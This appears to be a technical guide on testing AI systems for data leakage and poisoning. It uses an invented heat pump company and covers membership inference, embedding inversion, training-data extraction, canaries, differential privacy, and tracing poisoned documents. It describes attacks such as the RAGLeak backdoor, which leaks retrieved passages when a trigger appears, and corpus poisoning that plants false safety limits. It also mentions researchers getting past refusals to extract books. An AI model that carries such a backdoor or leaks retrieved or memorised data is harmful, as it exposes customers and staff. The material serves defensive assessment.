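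With retrieval on, keeping the full conversation history produced 3.6 to 4.9 times as many disclosures as clearing it after every turn. Keeping only the previous turn produced about as many disclosures as keeping the full history. A single-question test could therefore make a conversational system look much safer than it is.

This evidence is about training data, so the multipliers don't apply to documents in a corpus, but the experiment's method does. Khaderi and colleagues didn't count an item if it was already in the model's input, which excluded 29% to 53% of the apparent leaks in the main experiment. An assessor testing a corpus should similarly ignore a canary code that the tester typed earlier in the conversation. For every other code, the log should record whether it came from a passage retrieved on that turn or from one still in the history.

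If a support employee loses access to a folder during a conversation, passages retrieved earlier may remain in the prompt as part of the conversation history. The matrix should include one conversation in which the employee loses access after the third turn.

### An exam on a document

Someone questioning a company's public assistant may only want to learn whether the company has a particular document. This is called membership inference on the corpus. Suppose a journalist holds a leaked safety report on a faulty compressor and wants to know whether the heat pump company has received it. If the assistant gives details that appear only in that report, the journalist learns that the company has it, even though the assistant revealed no new text.

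Asking directly whether the report is in the collection often leads to a refusal. In *E-MIA* (Guan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker sets an exam on the document instead. The questions ask for details that are hard to guess, such as exact figures, section numbers, definitions and conditions. They take four forms: filling in a blank, choosing one answer, choosing two answers, and true or false. Software marks the replies, and the attacker concludes that the document is in the corpus if

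S(d) ≥ τ

Here S(d) is the exam score for document d, and τ is a threshold.

Some correct answers come from luck. Suppose an exam has five questions of each form and every choice question has four options. Guessing would correctly answer about 1 in 4 of the single-choice questions, 1 in 6 of those with two correct answers, and half of the true-or-false ones. The expected score is 5 × (0 + 1/4 + 1/6 + 1/2), or about 4.6 out of 20.

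Others come from what the model already knew, so the assessor needs controls. In these invented results, the copy of the company's system contains the safety report unless the table says otherwise:

| Test | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Exam on the report | 16 |
| Same exam after removing the report | 6 |
| Same exam with retrieval switched off | 5 |
| Exam on a similar report that was never in the corpus | 5 |

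The fall from 16 to 6 shows that the system's knowledge came from the report. If the score had stayed at 15 after the removal but dropped to 5 without retrieval, another document in the corpus would have to contain the same details, perhaps an email that quotes them. If it had stayed at 15 even without retrieval, the model would probably have learned the details in training, and the exam would provide no evidence about the corpus.

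A journalist can't remove documents from the company's system, so they have to rely on a threshold. To test the threshold, the assessor runs exams on perhaps 100 documents in the corpus and 100 similar ones outside it, then reports both error rates. The two sets should match in date and subject. Otherwise, the test may only distinguish old, widely quoted reports from new ones.

This test matters for documents whose presence reveals something sensitive, such as complaints, legal letters and medical notes. Publicly available manuals don't need it, because nobody is harmed by learning that a heat pump company has them.

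### Rebuilding text from embeddings

An embedding has to preserve a lot of a text's meaning for the search to work, and software can use that information to rebuild much of the wording. Companies sometimes protect embeddings, which look like meaningless lists of numbers, less carefully than the text they represent.

The best-known method is vec2text, which researchers at Cornell University published in 2023. It starts with a model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings. Given a stolen embedding e, the model makes a first guess at the text, x₀. The software then improves the guess in repeated steps:

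xₜ₊₁ = C(e, xₜ, φ(xₜ))

Here φ is the embedding model, φ(xₜ) is the embedding of the current guess, and C is a second model trained to correct the guess by comparing the two embeddings. In the researchers' tests, the method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. It does worse on longer passages, but recovering a name and a diagnosis may be enough to leak personal data.

Vec2text needs access to the embedding model. A later Cornell method, vec2vec, translates embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one, without needing any texts that both models have embedded. The researchers used the translations to infer subjects and some other details of the original documents, so a company can't rely on keeping the name of its embedding model secret to protect its documents.

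Systems that exchange embeddings to protect privacy face the same problem. In *Beyond Raw Context Transfer*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed one for hospitals that can't share their documents. Its first training stage teaches a small network to convert an embedding into a form that a language model can use to reconstruct the document. This makes the embeddings useful to other hospitals, but an attacker would also want to reconstruct the documents. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some leakage remains.

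Someone who has the embeddings and the same embedding model may not need an inversion method to recover a short secret. They can embed a likely sentence, such as "The maximum discount is 12%", with every percentage from 1 to 40 and compare the results with the stored embeddings. The correct sentence should match one almost perfectly if it was stored as its own passage. In a longer passage, the surrounding text would hide the match.

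The company should therefore treat an exposed vector database as exposed text. The database usually stores the passages next to the embeddings, and deleting the passages helps only a little. Anyone who can copy the database should have permission to read every document in it. The heat pump company's backup contractor can copy it, but nobody has cleared the contractor to read customers' tickets. Encryption protects a stolen backup if the thief doesn't have the key, but it doesn't help against somebody who controls the search program, because that program needs the key.

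### A language model bought from an attacker

A company that sets every permission correctly can still leak documents through the language model it installs. *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker supplies the model that writes the answers but has no access to the company's search software or documents. The model answers normally until a question contains a trigger, then outputs the retrieved passages in a disguised form that the attacker can turn back into text.

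Chen and colleagues tested small models from three families on medical conversations, company emails and program code. The attack succeeded 58% to 100% of the time, and the models' ordinary answers stayed about as good as before. Further fine-tuning on clean data didn't remove the backdoor.

The researchers counted an extraction as successful if its overlap with the retrieved text exceeded 0.5 on a standard measure. This worked poorly for code, where 40% to 44% of answers from models without a backdoor also passed. Ordinary answers about code often repeat the code, so the results for medical conversations and emails are more convincing. The attacker also poisoned 40% of the fine-tuning examples by default, which is realistic for someone selling a finished model but not for someone secretly adding examples to another developer's data.

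RAGLeak also undermines the canary tests. Searching the answers for "Heron-4417" finds nothing if the model has disguised the code. The assessor can flag answers that contain long stretches of unreadable text, but is unlikely to see one without knowing the trigger. The company has more control over what the model receives. Even a backdoored model can't disclose a passage it was never given, so filtering documents by account permissions before retrieval limits the attacker to those that the attacker's own account may read.

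The heat pump company's ticket archive shows why that limit matters. The assistant currently answers every customer from the whole archive, and an attacker would need only a customer account. If the search gave customers only their own tickets, the same backdoor would reveal almost nothing new.

### Output checks and query limits

An output check compares the answer with the retrieved passages or looks for canary codes and personal data. It can stop a model from copying out a page, but it can also block an answer to a customer who needs the exact wording of a safety instruction. The company has to choose how many consecutive words the assistant may quote and measure how many legitimate answers that limit would block.

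These checks depend on recognising the text. Chen and colleagues tested three detection methods, one of them designed around canaries. The methods reduced the success rate by up to 100 percentage points for a backdoor that copied passages word for word, but changed it by at most 10 points for RAGLeak.

Query limits work better against large-scale copying. At 50 questions a day, an attack that needs 250 takes five days from one account, or one day from five accounts, so the limit has to reflect how easily people can open new accounts. If each question returns three new passages, copying the company's 5,000-page wiki takes at least 1,667 questions, even if each page is a single passage. But one question is enough to obtain one known secret, and a strict limit would annoy installers who use the assistant all day. The company could instead limit the number of different documents that an account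 receives each day, which affects someone copying the corpus much more than someone asking repeatedly about one fault.

### Differentially private retrieval

Differential privacy limits how much any single document can affect an answer. Take two corpora, D and D′, that differ in one document. A system M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible answers E,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

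The parameter ε limits how different the answers may be. At ε = 0, the document has no effect. The parameter δ is a small allowance for cases that break this limit. The figures below ignore δ and assume that an attacker initially sees a 50% chance that a document is in the corpus. They show how certain one answer could make the attacker.

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible certainty after one answer |
|---|---|---|
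| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95% |
| 5 | 148 | 99% |

A product described as "differentially private" with an ε of 5 per answer therefore guarantees very little privacy. The ε values also add up across answers. By the simplest method, ten answers at 0.1 each total 1, and a hundred total 10. More careful methods give lower totals for long series, but the company still needs to limit the number of questions. The assessor should ask whether a stated ε covers one answer or an account's whole history.

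*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea by having the model answer the question from each retrieved passage separately. The software counts how many of these answers contain each word, looks for a clear gap in the counts, and releases the words with counts above the gap. The model then answers the question using only those words and what it learned in training.

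Suppose the software retrieves 20 passages about warranty claims. The words "form" and "W2" each appear in 14 of the 20 answers, and the next most common word appears in five. The rule requires a gap of more than two, and this gap is nine. Changing one document could change each count by only one, so it couldn't close the gap. Because the gap itself could reveal something, the software adds random noise to it and subtracts a safety margin before deciding whether to release the words. If the result is too small, it releases no words, and the model has to answer without the corpus.

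The method therefore works best for short facts that many documents share. Tang and colleagues tested it on two sets of general-knowledge questions, where most answers are one to four tokens long. The maximum discount is on a single wiki page, so the method would normally keep it out of the answer, as intended. But this makes the assistant useless to a support employee who needs the discount. The method also requires 21 calls to the language model for 20 passages, instead of one.

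Differential privacy here protects single documents, not people or secrets, so a customer with 40 tickets gets a much weaker guarantee than one with a single ticket. If 40 tickets quote the installer's password, it could become one of the most common words, and the software would then release it. The company still has to remove such passwords and filter by permission before adding differential privacy.

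## Testing whether a model reveals its training data

Permission filters can't protect text that a model memorised in training, because weights have no access settings and anyone who can query the model queries all of it.

The heat pump company's sorting model outputs only "urgent" or "routine", so nobody can get a ticket's text out of it through its normal interface. But suppose the company also plans to fine-tune a small model on 50,000 old support replies to draft answers to customers. That model could reproduce any text it memorises from those replies.

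### Why models memorise some text

A passage that appears once in the training data usually changes the weights only slightly, and learning from other text may partly undo the change. Repeating the passage 200 times pushes the weights in the same direction each time. A model can't predict a phone number from general knowledge of the language, so it can only get better at predicting the number by retaining it in some form.

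*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more training text when the model is larger, the text appears more often in the training data, or the prompt is longer. All three relationships are log-linear, so each tenfold increase in one of these factors adds about the same amount to the share of text reproduced. For example, if going from one copy to ten adds three percentage points, going from ten to 100 adds about three more. A longer prompt gives the model more context for finding the right passage, without changing what it has memorised.

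These tendencies have exceptions. In *Shared Path* (2025), a study of multilingual models, memorisation generally rose with model size, but the largest model in one family memorised less. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates of the share of training sequences memorised that range from 0.1% to 10%.

### From GPT-2 to production models

According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the first large extraction study, in 2021, recovered hundreds of word-for-word training sequences from GPT-2, some of them rare and sensitive. Later studies tested commercial chat assistants, whose developers train them to refuse requests for training data and often filter their answers too.

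Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of these in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening from a book, then repeatedly asked it to continue. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. These are the results for the first *Harry Potter* novel:

| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Researchers had to get past a refusal |
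|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The table can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed between them and each figure comes from a single run. Most of the experiments on other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers mainly chose books that an open model was known to have memorised. All the developers have since released newer models, so the percentages may no longer apply. The results also may not carry over to support tickets, because most of them don't appear online in many copies as a famous novel does.

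A model that refuses to reproduce a text may still have memorized it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 405B reproduced a lot of book text before it was trained as an assistant, and very little afterward. Fine-tuning the assistant version on one novelist's books made it reproduce most of that text again, including text by other authors.

Their best-known result is that fine-tuned commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, disputes how they measured this. The measure counts any run of five matching words and combines the matches from 100 answers per excerpt. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts also contained detailed plot summaries, which a good model could use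 to rebuild short phrases. On one novel, GPT-4o scored 19.4% on this measure after fine-tuning on synthetic stories, although it never copied more than 18 words in a row.

Liu and colleagues' own figures partly support the objection. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 76.6% of the words counted as reproduced were in matches of five to nine words. But matches of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of *Coraline*, which chance can't explain. Cooper also accepts the long matches as genuine. Fine-tuning can therefore bring out memorised text, but the 85–90% figure doesn't show how much. A company that fine-tunes a model should test whether the model reveals the original developer's training data as well as the company's own.

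### An extraction test

The test needs passages that the model never saw, so the company should set some aside at random before training. For the reply-drafting model, the assessor then does the following:

1. Choose passages from each kind of text separately, such as ordinary replies, templates, computer code and quoted customer emails. Include passages in which the scan for personal data found many copies.
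2. For each group, choose similar unseen passages with the same length, source and range of dates.
3. Split each passage into an opening of 50 tokens and a target of the next 50. Check that the opening doesn't already contain the secret.
4. Give the model the opening and sample 100 continuations, using the settings that customers will get.
5. Count exact matches, then near matches that differ from the target by at most five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens. Score phone numbers and passwords separately, because an otherwise perfect match with one wrong digit doesn't reveal the number.
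6. Report the results for seen and unseen passages side by side, for each kind of text.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show why the unseen passages matter. They gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 newer ones. The last column below shows the false positive rate they calculated from the newer passages.

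| Length of target | Training passages reproduced exactly | Expected without memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the short matches could therefore have occurred because the text was predictable. With 50 tokens, the model reproduced only one of the newer passages, and that text turned out to have been in the training data.

The same comparison can give a verdict on a single passage. If N unseen passages go through the test, and m of them score at least as high as the suspect passage, then

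p-value = (1 + m) / (N + 1)

The score is the probability that the model writes the target. If none of 199 unseen passages scores as high as the target, the p-value is 1/200, or 0.5%. An assessor who tests 1,000 passages at this level should expect up to about five false alarms.

A phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, so the usual minimum length can't apply to it. That makes the comparison even more important, and testers can also compare the model with the original version, before fine-tuning. If the original also completes a reply with the company's phone number, the fine-tuning data may not be the source. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) used a reference model in this way. The model under test completed 1.6% of one set of Python functions nearly word for word, but the reference model completed 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions were reproduced by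 the model under test and not by the reference model.

Users don't normally prompt a model with the first 50 tokens of a training document. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared such openings with ordinary sentences as prompts. At most 0.03% of answers to ordinary sentences were complete copies of 50 tokens or more, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% of answers to training openings. But with no prompt, the models reproduced about as much training text as with the openings, or more, in three of four combinations of model and training data. Most of it was repeated licences, code and templates. The assessor should therefore add some ordinary questions and some empty prompts, and report the results for each type of prompt separately.

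### One answer or many

Many published tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. These tests need little compute and give the same result every time, but they can miss text that the model would often produce in normal use.

Greedy decoding, which always picks the model's top-ranked token, can miss training data that random sampling would reveal. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. A model produced the first 36 tokens of a training passage correctly but ranked the correct 37th token second, so greedy decoding chose the wrong token and never returned to the passage. With ordinary random sampling, the model reproduced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

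If one sample reproduces the target with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent samples does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each sample independently has a probability p = 0.162 of revealing a piece of training data, the chance that at least one of ten samples reveals it is 1 − 0.838¹⁰, or about 83%. With 17 samples, the chance is 95%. If p is only 1%, the chance is 63% after 100 samples and 95% after 300. Someone looking for a password needs only one correct answer and can check each guess by trying it.

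An assessor who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate p, the probability that one sample reproduces the target, without sampling. p is the product of the probabilities of the target's tokens, each given the text before it. On 10,000 passages from Enron emails, Hayes and colleagues found that greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages from one model, while taking many samples extracted up to 9.04%. For a larger model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

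Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk of leakage when someone queries the model only once or twice. The smaller model had to be sampled more than 17 times before the number of passages with at least a 50% chance of appearing matched the number extracted by greedy decoding. The assessor should therefore report the number of samples with every extraction rate.

Some memorised text is practically impossible to extract by sampling. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, using a newer book by the same author for comparison. Only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Extracting the least probable passages that still counted as evidence would take more attempts than anyone could make. A model may therefore have memorised a passage even if testers fail to extract it.

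### Canaries and exposure

Canaries remove the need to find comparable unseen text, because the assessor knows every alternative that could have been planted. Before training, the assessor generates a random six-digit code and adds a sentence such as "The internal reference for this reply is 482915" to the training data. The code must be random, since a model might assign 123456 a higher probability than other codes without having seen the sentence.

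After training, the assessor calculates how likely the model finds each of the million possible codes in that sentence, then ranks them from most to least likely. Exposure is

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

For a six-digit code, log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.9. The assessor can plant several canaries and repeat them different numbers of times to see how much repetition matters. These results are invented:

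| Copies in the training data | Rank of the code | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210,000 | 2.3 bits |
| 4 | 1,000 | 10.0 bits |
| 16 | 1 | 19.9 bits |

If the model had learned nothing, every rank would be equally likely. The first canary would rank at least this high 21% of the time, so its rank is little evidence of learning. The second would rank at least as high as it did only 0.1% of the time, which is good evidence that the model learned something about the code, even though 999 other codes rank above it.

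The code can rank first among the candidates even if the model rarely writes it. If each sample produces it with probability 1 in 10,000, an attacker needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. But an attacker who can see the token probabilities can rank the candidates too, and will find the code at the top.

The company must add canaries to the training data before it trains the model. If it has already trained the model, it must add them and train again, and it can't add any to the pretraining data of a model it rents. A low exposure is also weak evidence that the model won't reveal text unlike the canaries, such as a whole letter that appears in 40 replies.

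### What membership inference claims to measure

Membership inference asks a narrower question than extraction: did the model train on this document? The E-MIA exam does this for documents in a retrieval corpus. For training data, most methods start from the observation that models tend to give higher probabilities to text they trained on, as *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (2023) explains. The simplest method calculates the average loss over a document's T tokens:

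L = −(1/T) Σ log p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens)

In a simple membership inference test, the tester measures the model's loss on a document and classifies the document as training data if the loss is below a threshold. Common phrases also have a low loss, even if the model wasn't trained on the document, so better methods compare the loss with a second model's loss on the same document or with the model's loss on slightly reworded versions.

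To evaluate a membership test, researchers need documents that were in the training data and documents that weren't. They have often used web pages from before and after the model's training cutoff. Suppose an assessor did this with the company's replies, and the warranty form changed from W1 to W2 just after the cutoff. A program could separate the two groups by looking for "W2", without querying the model. If a membership test separates them equally well, the result doesn't show whether the test detected training or just the date.

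*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) calls such programs blind baselines and names two causes besides dates. Researchers may collect the two sets in slightly different ways, and sets that look alike on average may still contain unusual documents that are easy to tell apart. A difference in topics has the same effect. If most of the training documents are about boilers and most of the others are about heat pumps, a program can usually tell which set a document came from by its words alone.

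Membership may also be hard to detect even with a good comparison. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that a document leaves little trace when a model trains on it once among a huge number of others. Documents inside and outside the training data share many phrases, which makes the distinction between them less clear. Fine-tuning with several passes over a small dataset could leave a much stronger trace.

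### "Leak It"

*Leak It* (Maricato, August 2026) applied blind baselines to methods that work only from a model's sampled answers. It tested four Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion weights, and OLMo-1B, all of which have public training data.

On WikiMIA, a benchmark that separates training documents from unseen ones by date, a blind classifier using only the words in each document had an AUC of 0.97. A score measuring how well the model's samples recovered the rest of each document had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. On MIMIR, which takes both groups from the same corpus, the blind classifier still reached 0.646. Adding the recovery score raised this by 0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.009 to 0.024. The blind classifier should have scored close to 0.5 if the two groups were alike, so MIMIR probably wasn't perfectly controlled either.

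Maricato then tested extraction on 500 training documents containing an email address or phone number. The model received the text just before the address or number and produced 32 continuations. A document counted as leaking if the exact address or number appeared in these but didn't appear when the model received an unrelated opening. The results for the largest Pythia model were uneven:

| Documents | Number tested | Leaked |
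|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 16.6% |
| With an email address | 300 | 21.3% |
| With a phone number | 200 | 9.5% |
| Code, markup or configuration | 95 | 35.8% |
| Prose | 405 | 12.1% |

The rate was only 5.6% for the smallest model. The difference between code and prose was even greater for longer passages. Samples from a smaller Pythia model recovered an average of 71% of the five-word sequences in the rest of each code document from the training data, compared with 27% for unseen code documents. For Wikipedia, the difference between training and unseen documents was about one percentage point.

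Removing duplicates from the training data made no measurable difference to how often the models leaked addresses and numbers. The rate was 12.8% for the original model and 14.0% for the version trained on deduplicated data. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that earlier research found up to ten times less memorisation after deduplication. The deduplicated model was trained on its smaller dataset about one and a half times over, which may have cancelled some of the benefit, and 500 documents are too few to detect a small improvement.

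Maricato argues that privacy audits should report extraction for each document instead of one average membership score. A simple calculation shows why. If a test identifies 2% of training documents perfectly and can't distinguish the other 98% from unseen ones, its AUC is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51, which looks harmless. In a set of 50,000 replies, that 2% is 1,000 replies, some of which may contain a customer's phone number.

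The 16.6% could be too high, however, because a model might guess an address it hasn't memorised. If the real opening mentions Claire Morel and her employer's website, the model might work out her email address from the usual format. The test with an unrelated opening doesn't rule this out, because it only shows that the model doesn't write an address after every opening. Testing similar documents that the model never saw would show how often it guesses correctly. The models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates don't describe today's commercial assistants.

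### Membership tests with a controlled split

Membership inference is more useful when the documents the model sees are chosen at random. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) creates such a test from open models that have public training data and saved checkpoints. It takes a checkpoint from partway through training and compares the text the model had already seen with the text the model saw later. Both come from the same data, so they should not differ in date or topic.

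The heat pump company can set aside 1,000 of its replies at random before fine-tuning. It should keep all replies to the same customer or from the same template in one group, so that near-copies don't end up in both groups and blur the comparison. After training, the assessor first checks that a blind classifier can't tell the held-out replies from the training replies, then runs the membership test.

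Suppose the test flags 120 of 1,000 replies used in training and 10 of the 1,000 set aside. The model clearly reveals something about which replies it trained on, and the company can use the same test to see whether fewer passes over the data would reduce this. A flag is weaker evidence that any one reply was used in training. If one in 100 letters in a pile was in the training data, only about 11% of the test's flags would be right.

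None of this lets the company prove that the model it rents was trained on a particular document, because the company has no random split of the training data. A long extracted passage is better evidence if the prompt didn't supply it and the model doesn't reproduce comparable text it hasn't seen.

### Differentially private training

Differentially private training limits how much one training example can affect the finished model. The definition is the same as for retrieval, except that it compares two training sets that differ in one example, rather than two corpora. The usual method caps the size of each example's gradient (the change it would make to the weights) and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients before every update.

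Suppose a model trained without Claire Morel's reply has a 0.1% chance of writing her phone number at least once in 1,000 samples. If her reply is in the training data, an ε of 1 limits that chance to about 0.27% (0.1% × 2.72), ignoring δ. With an ε of 8, the multiplier is 2,981, so the guarantee rules out practically nothing. The actual risk may be much lower than the guarantee allows, but the company would have to test the model to find out.

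Maricato considers differential privacy the only mitigation with a guarantee, but cites research in which some individual records remained exposed despite its use. The guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no extraction test can cover. As with retrieval, a phone number repeated in 40 replies gets much weaker protection unless the company treats all 40 as one example. Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning does not protect the pretraining text.

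The noise usually makes the model less accurate, especially on unusual cases with few examples. Handling each example's gradient separately also takes more computation and memory. With only 50,000 replies, the company may need a large ε to get a useful model. It could compare drafts from models trained with several values of ε, and plant a canary once in each training set to check the software. At an ε of 1, a six-digit canary should almost never rank first, so if several do, the implementation is probably faulty.

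## Reporting, removing and retesting

A written finding should let somebody who wasn't there repeat the test and decide what to fix first. These are two invented findings from the heat pump company, with questions asked on a copy of the system and 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Poisoned support article | Salary file |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Wiki page on fault E41 that gives too high a refrigerant pressure limit | "Pay review 2026", a spreadsheet attached to a wiki page |
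| Route in | A customer's email became a ticket, and a script copied the ticket's "solution" to the wiki | A personnel employee attached it with the default setting, which lets all staff read it |
| Who is affected | Any customer who asks about the limit; the live log shows 35 false answers in 12 days | 300 employees and 12 contractors through the wiki; 60 support staff through the assistant |
| Measured rate | False limit in 22 of 40 answers: 55% (40% to 69%) | Search returned the file for 20 of 20 questions from a support account: 100% (84% to 100%) |
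| Evidence kept | The page and its hash, the email, the retrieved passages, full answers, versions of the model and index | Permission settings, retrieval log, record of who opened the file, answers with the pay figures hidden |

The report should include reassuring results too. None of the twenty questions asked from a customer account returned the salary file, because the company now limits customers to manuals and fault pages. The interval for the leak rate is 0% to 16%, so the assessor should also check the permission setting.

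The evidence has to stay out of every folder the assistant searches. The report on fault E41 quotes the false limit, so the assistant may start repeating that limit if somebody saves the report on the wiki.

### Rating the two findings

It's better to show the ratings separately than to multiply them into one score.

| | Poisoned support article | Salary file |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | High: every customer | Medium: staff only |
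| Harm | High: somebody could be injured | Medium: a serious loss of privacy, but no physical danger |
| Ease of repetition | High: one more email would do it | High: any support employee can ask |

For the article, ease of repetition means how easily an attacker could plant another one after the company deletes the first. For the salary file, it means how easily someone else could get the same figures.

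The company should decide in advance what it will do in response to the ratings. For example, it might stop the assistant from answering questions on a whole subject whenever harm and one other rating are high. Under that rule, pressure questions would go to a person starting today. Even the low end of the article's interval, 40%, would justify that decision, so nobody needs to ask more questions first. The salary file doesn't meet the rule, but changing its permissions takes a minute, so there is no reason to wait.

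### Tracing a wrong answer to its documents

If the first sign of trouble had been a complaint from an installer, an engineer could have used the retrieval log to narrow the investigation to the few passages that the model received. Without a log, an engineer has to rerun the question, which may retrieve different passages if the index has changed.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a system called RAGForensics that automates the next part. It needs the question, the wrong answer, the text of the corpus, and the ability to query the search and a language model. It doesn't need any model's weights, so the heat pump company could use it with a rented model. It works as follows:

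1. Search for the question and take the top five passages.
2. Ask a language model whether each passage pushes towards the wrong answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
3. Set aside the passages that do, and search again without them.
4. Stop when five passages have passed the check.

The researchers tested RAGForensics against three attacks on three question sets, with 50 wrong answers for each combination and five planted passages per question. It classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly, wrongly flagging at most 2.7% of clean passages and missing at most 3.2% of planted ones. When the researchers tried to fool the checking model, for example by putting the correct answer into the planted passages, these maximums rose to 4.3% and 4.7%.

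Such error rates are less of a problem here than in a scan of millions of documents, because the complaint leaves only a few passages to check. The reported figures apply to a test in which about half the passages were planted, but real complaints will often have other causes. If the system wrongly flags 2% of clean passages, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one of five clean passages about 10% of the time.

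RAGForensics also can't distinguish an attack from an honest mistake, since an outdated manual leads the system to the wrong limit too. The company wants to remove both kinds of document, but it needs to know where a document came from to find out whether somebody meant harm.

After removing the flagged passages, Zhang, Liu and colleagues ask the question again. If the answer is still wrong, they conclude that poisoning wasn't the cause. That conclusion seems premature for an assistant with caches and memory, which can keep a false answer after the passages are removed. Their method also doesn't work on attacks that aim for any wrong answer instead of a particular one.

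*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) introduced TRACE, a method that doesn't need a complaint. It measures how strongly each token in a retrieved passage affects how likely the model is to begin its reply with a phrase such as "Yes, the answer is:".

influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖

Here x is the text given to the model, xᵢ is one token of that text, and y is the opening phrase. The gradient ∇ shows how the probability of y would change if the numbers representing xᵢ changed slightly, and the bars give the gradient's length. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. In its balanced setting, it keeps phrases that recur in at least four of the five passages. It then measures influence on each of those phrases and raises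 an alarm if the same influential tokens recur in at least three passages. If four passages depend on "45 bar", that phrase is probably the planted answer.

With this setting, TRACE detected about 88% of poisoned sets of passages and wrongly flagged about 13% of clean ones. For about 81% of the poisoned sets, the words it reported included part of the attacker's answer. But the false positive rate rose to 39% on 17 clean sets in which at least three passages supported the correct answer. A company whose manuals agree with each other would often retrieve sets like these.

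Chen, Chen and colleagues report that TRACE detected at least as many poisoned sets as RAGForensics in every comparison. On one model, it took about 1 second per question, compared with 9 seconds for RAGForensics. However, they used TRACE's most sensitive setting and didn't give false positive rates for the comparison.

TRACE requires the model's gradients, which the heat pump company can't get from the model it rents. It flags a set of passages without identifying which ones are poisoned, and it hasn't been validated on cases with only one planted document. It would therefore be a poor choice for fault E41, where one article caused the wrong answers.

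### Removing a document from every store

Deleting the wiki page wouldn't be enough, because its text may have spread to several other places. The company should work through them in order:

1. Quarantine the article by making the search skip its passages. Save a copy as evidence.
2. Delete the text from the source. The ticket and the email have to go too, or the script may copy the false limit back to the wiki. If the version history has a correct page, restore it.
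3. Delete the passages and embeddings from the index. Search for the false limit as well as the file name, since other pages may quote it.
4. Clear the caches, including saved answers, since deleted text can survive there, as ConfusedPilot showed.
5. Keep a list of deletions for backups, which staff often can't edit. Apply the list whenever somebody restores one.
6. Check the assistant's memory for notes from every conversation that retrieved the article. The assistant may have reworded the limit, so a search for the exact number can miss it.
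7. Revoke any credentials in the document. This should happen first if the document contains a working password, since deleting the document doesn't disable the password.
8. Close the route in. Here, a person should approve each solution before the script copies it.

The salary file needs a different second step because the personnel department still uses it. The company should move it to a restricted folder and change the default setting that exposed it. Somebody also has to check the access log to see who has already read the file and decide whom to tell.

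Testing only the language model can't confirm that all of this worked. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) concludes that model tests aren't sufficient to show that data has been removed from stores outside the model, or that it remains removed after later updates.

### Repeating the test

The assessor asks the same 40 questions again with the same settings. If no answer contains the false limit, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. Getting that upper bound below 1% would take about 300 questions without a failure. The assessor should reword some of them, in case a filter now recognises only the original questions.

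This test would pass even if the company had deleted the article but left the route open. The assessor should therefore send a new harmless false statement to the copy's support address and check that it doesn't reach the index.

The repaired system must also still be useful. Suppose it answered 180 of 200 ordinary questions correctly before the repair and 176 afterwards, because six answers got worse and two got better. A drop this small could be due to chance. But if five of the six are about fault E41, the company has probably deleted its only page on that fault and needs to write a new one. For the salary file, the equivalent check is whether the personnel department can still find it, since a system that blocked everybody would also pass the leakage test.

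### Repairing a trained model

| Method | What it needs | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | A saved model from before the bad data arrived | Poison from before that date; the model also loses anything useful it learned since |
| Retraining on cleaned data | The data, and enough computing power | The effect of any bad examples that nobody found |
| Unlearning | The weights, and usually the examples to forget | Possibly the information itself, in a form that is harder to see |
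| Output filter | Control over answers before users see them | Everything in the weights, and any answer the filter doesn't recognise |

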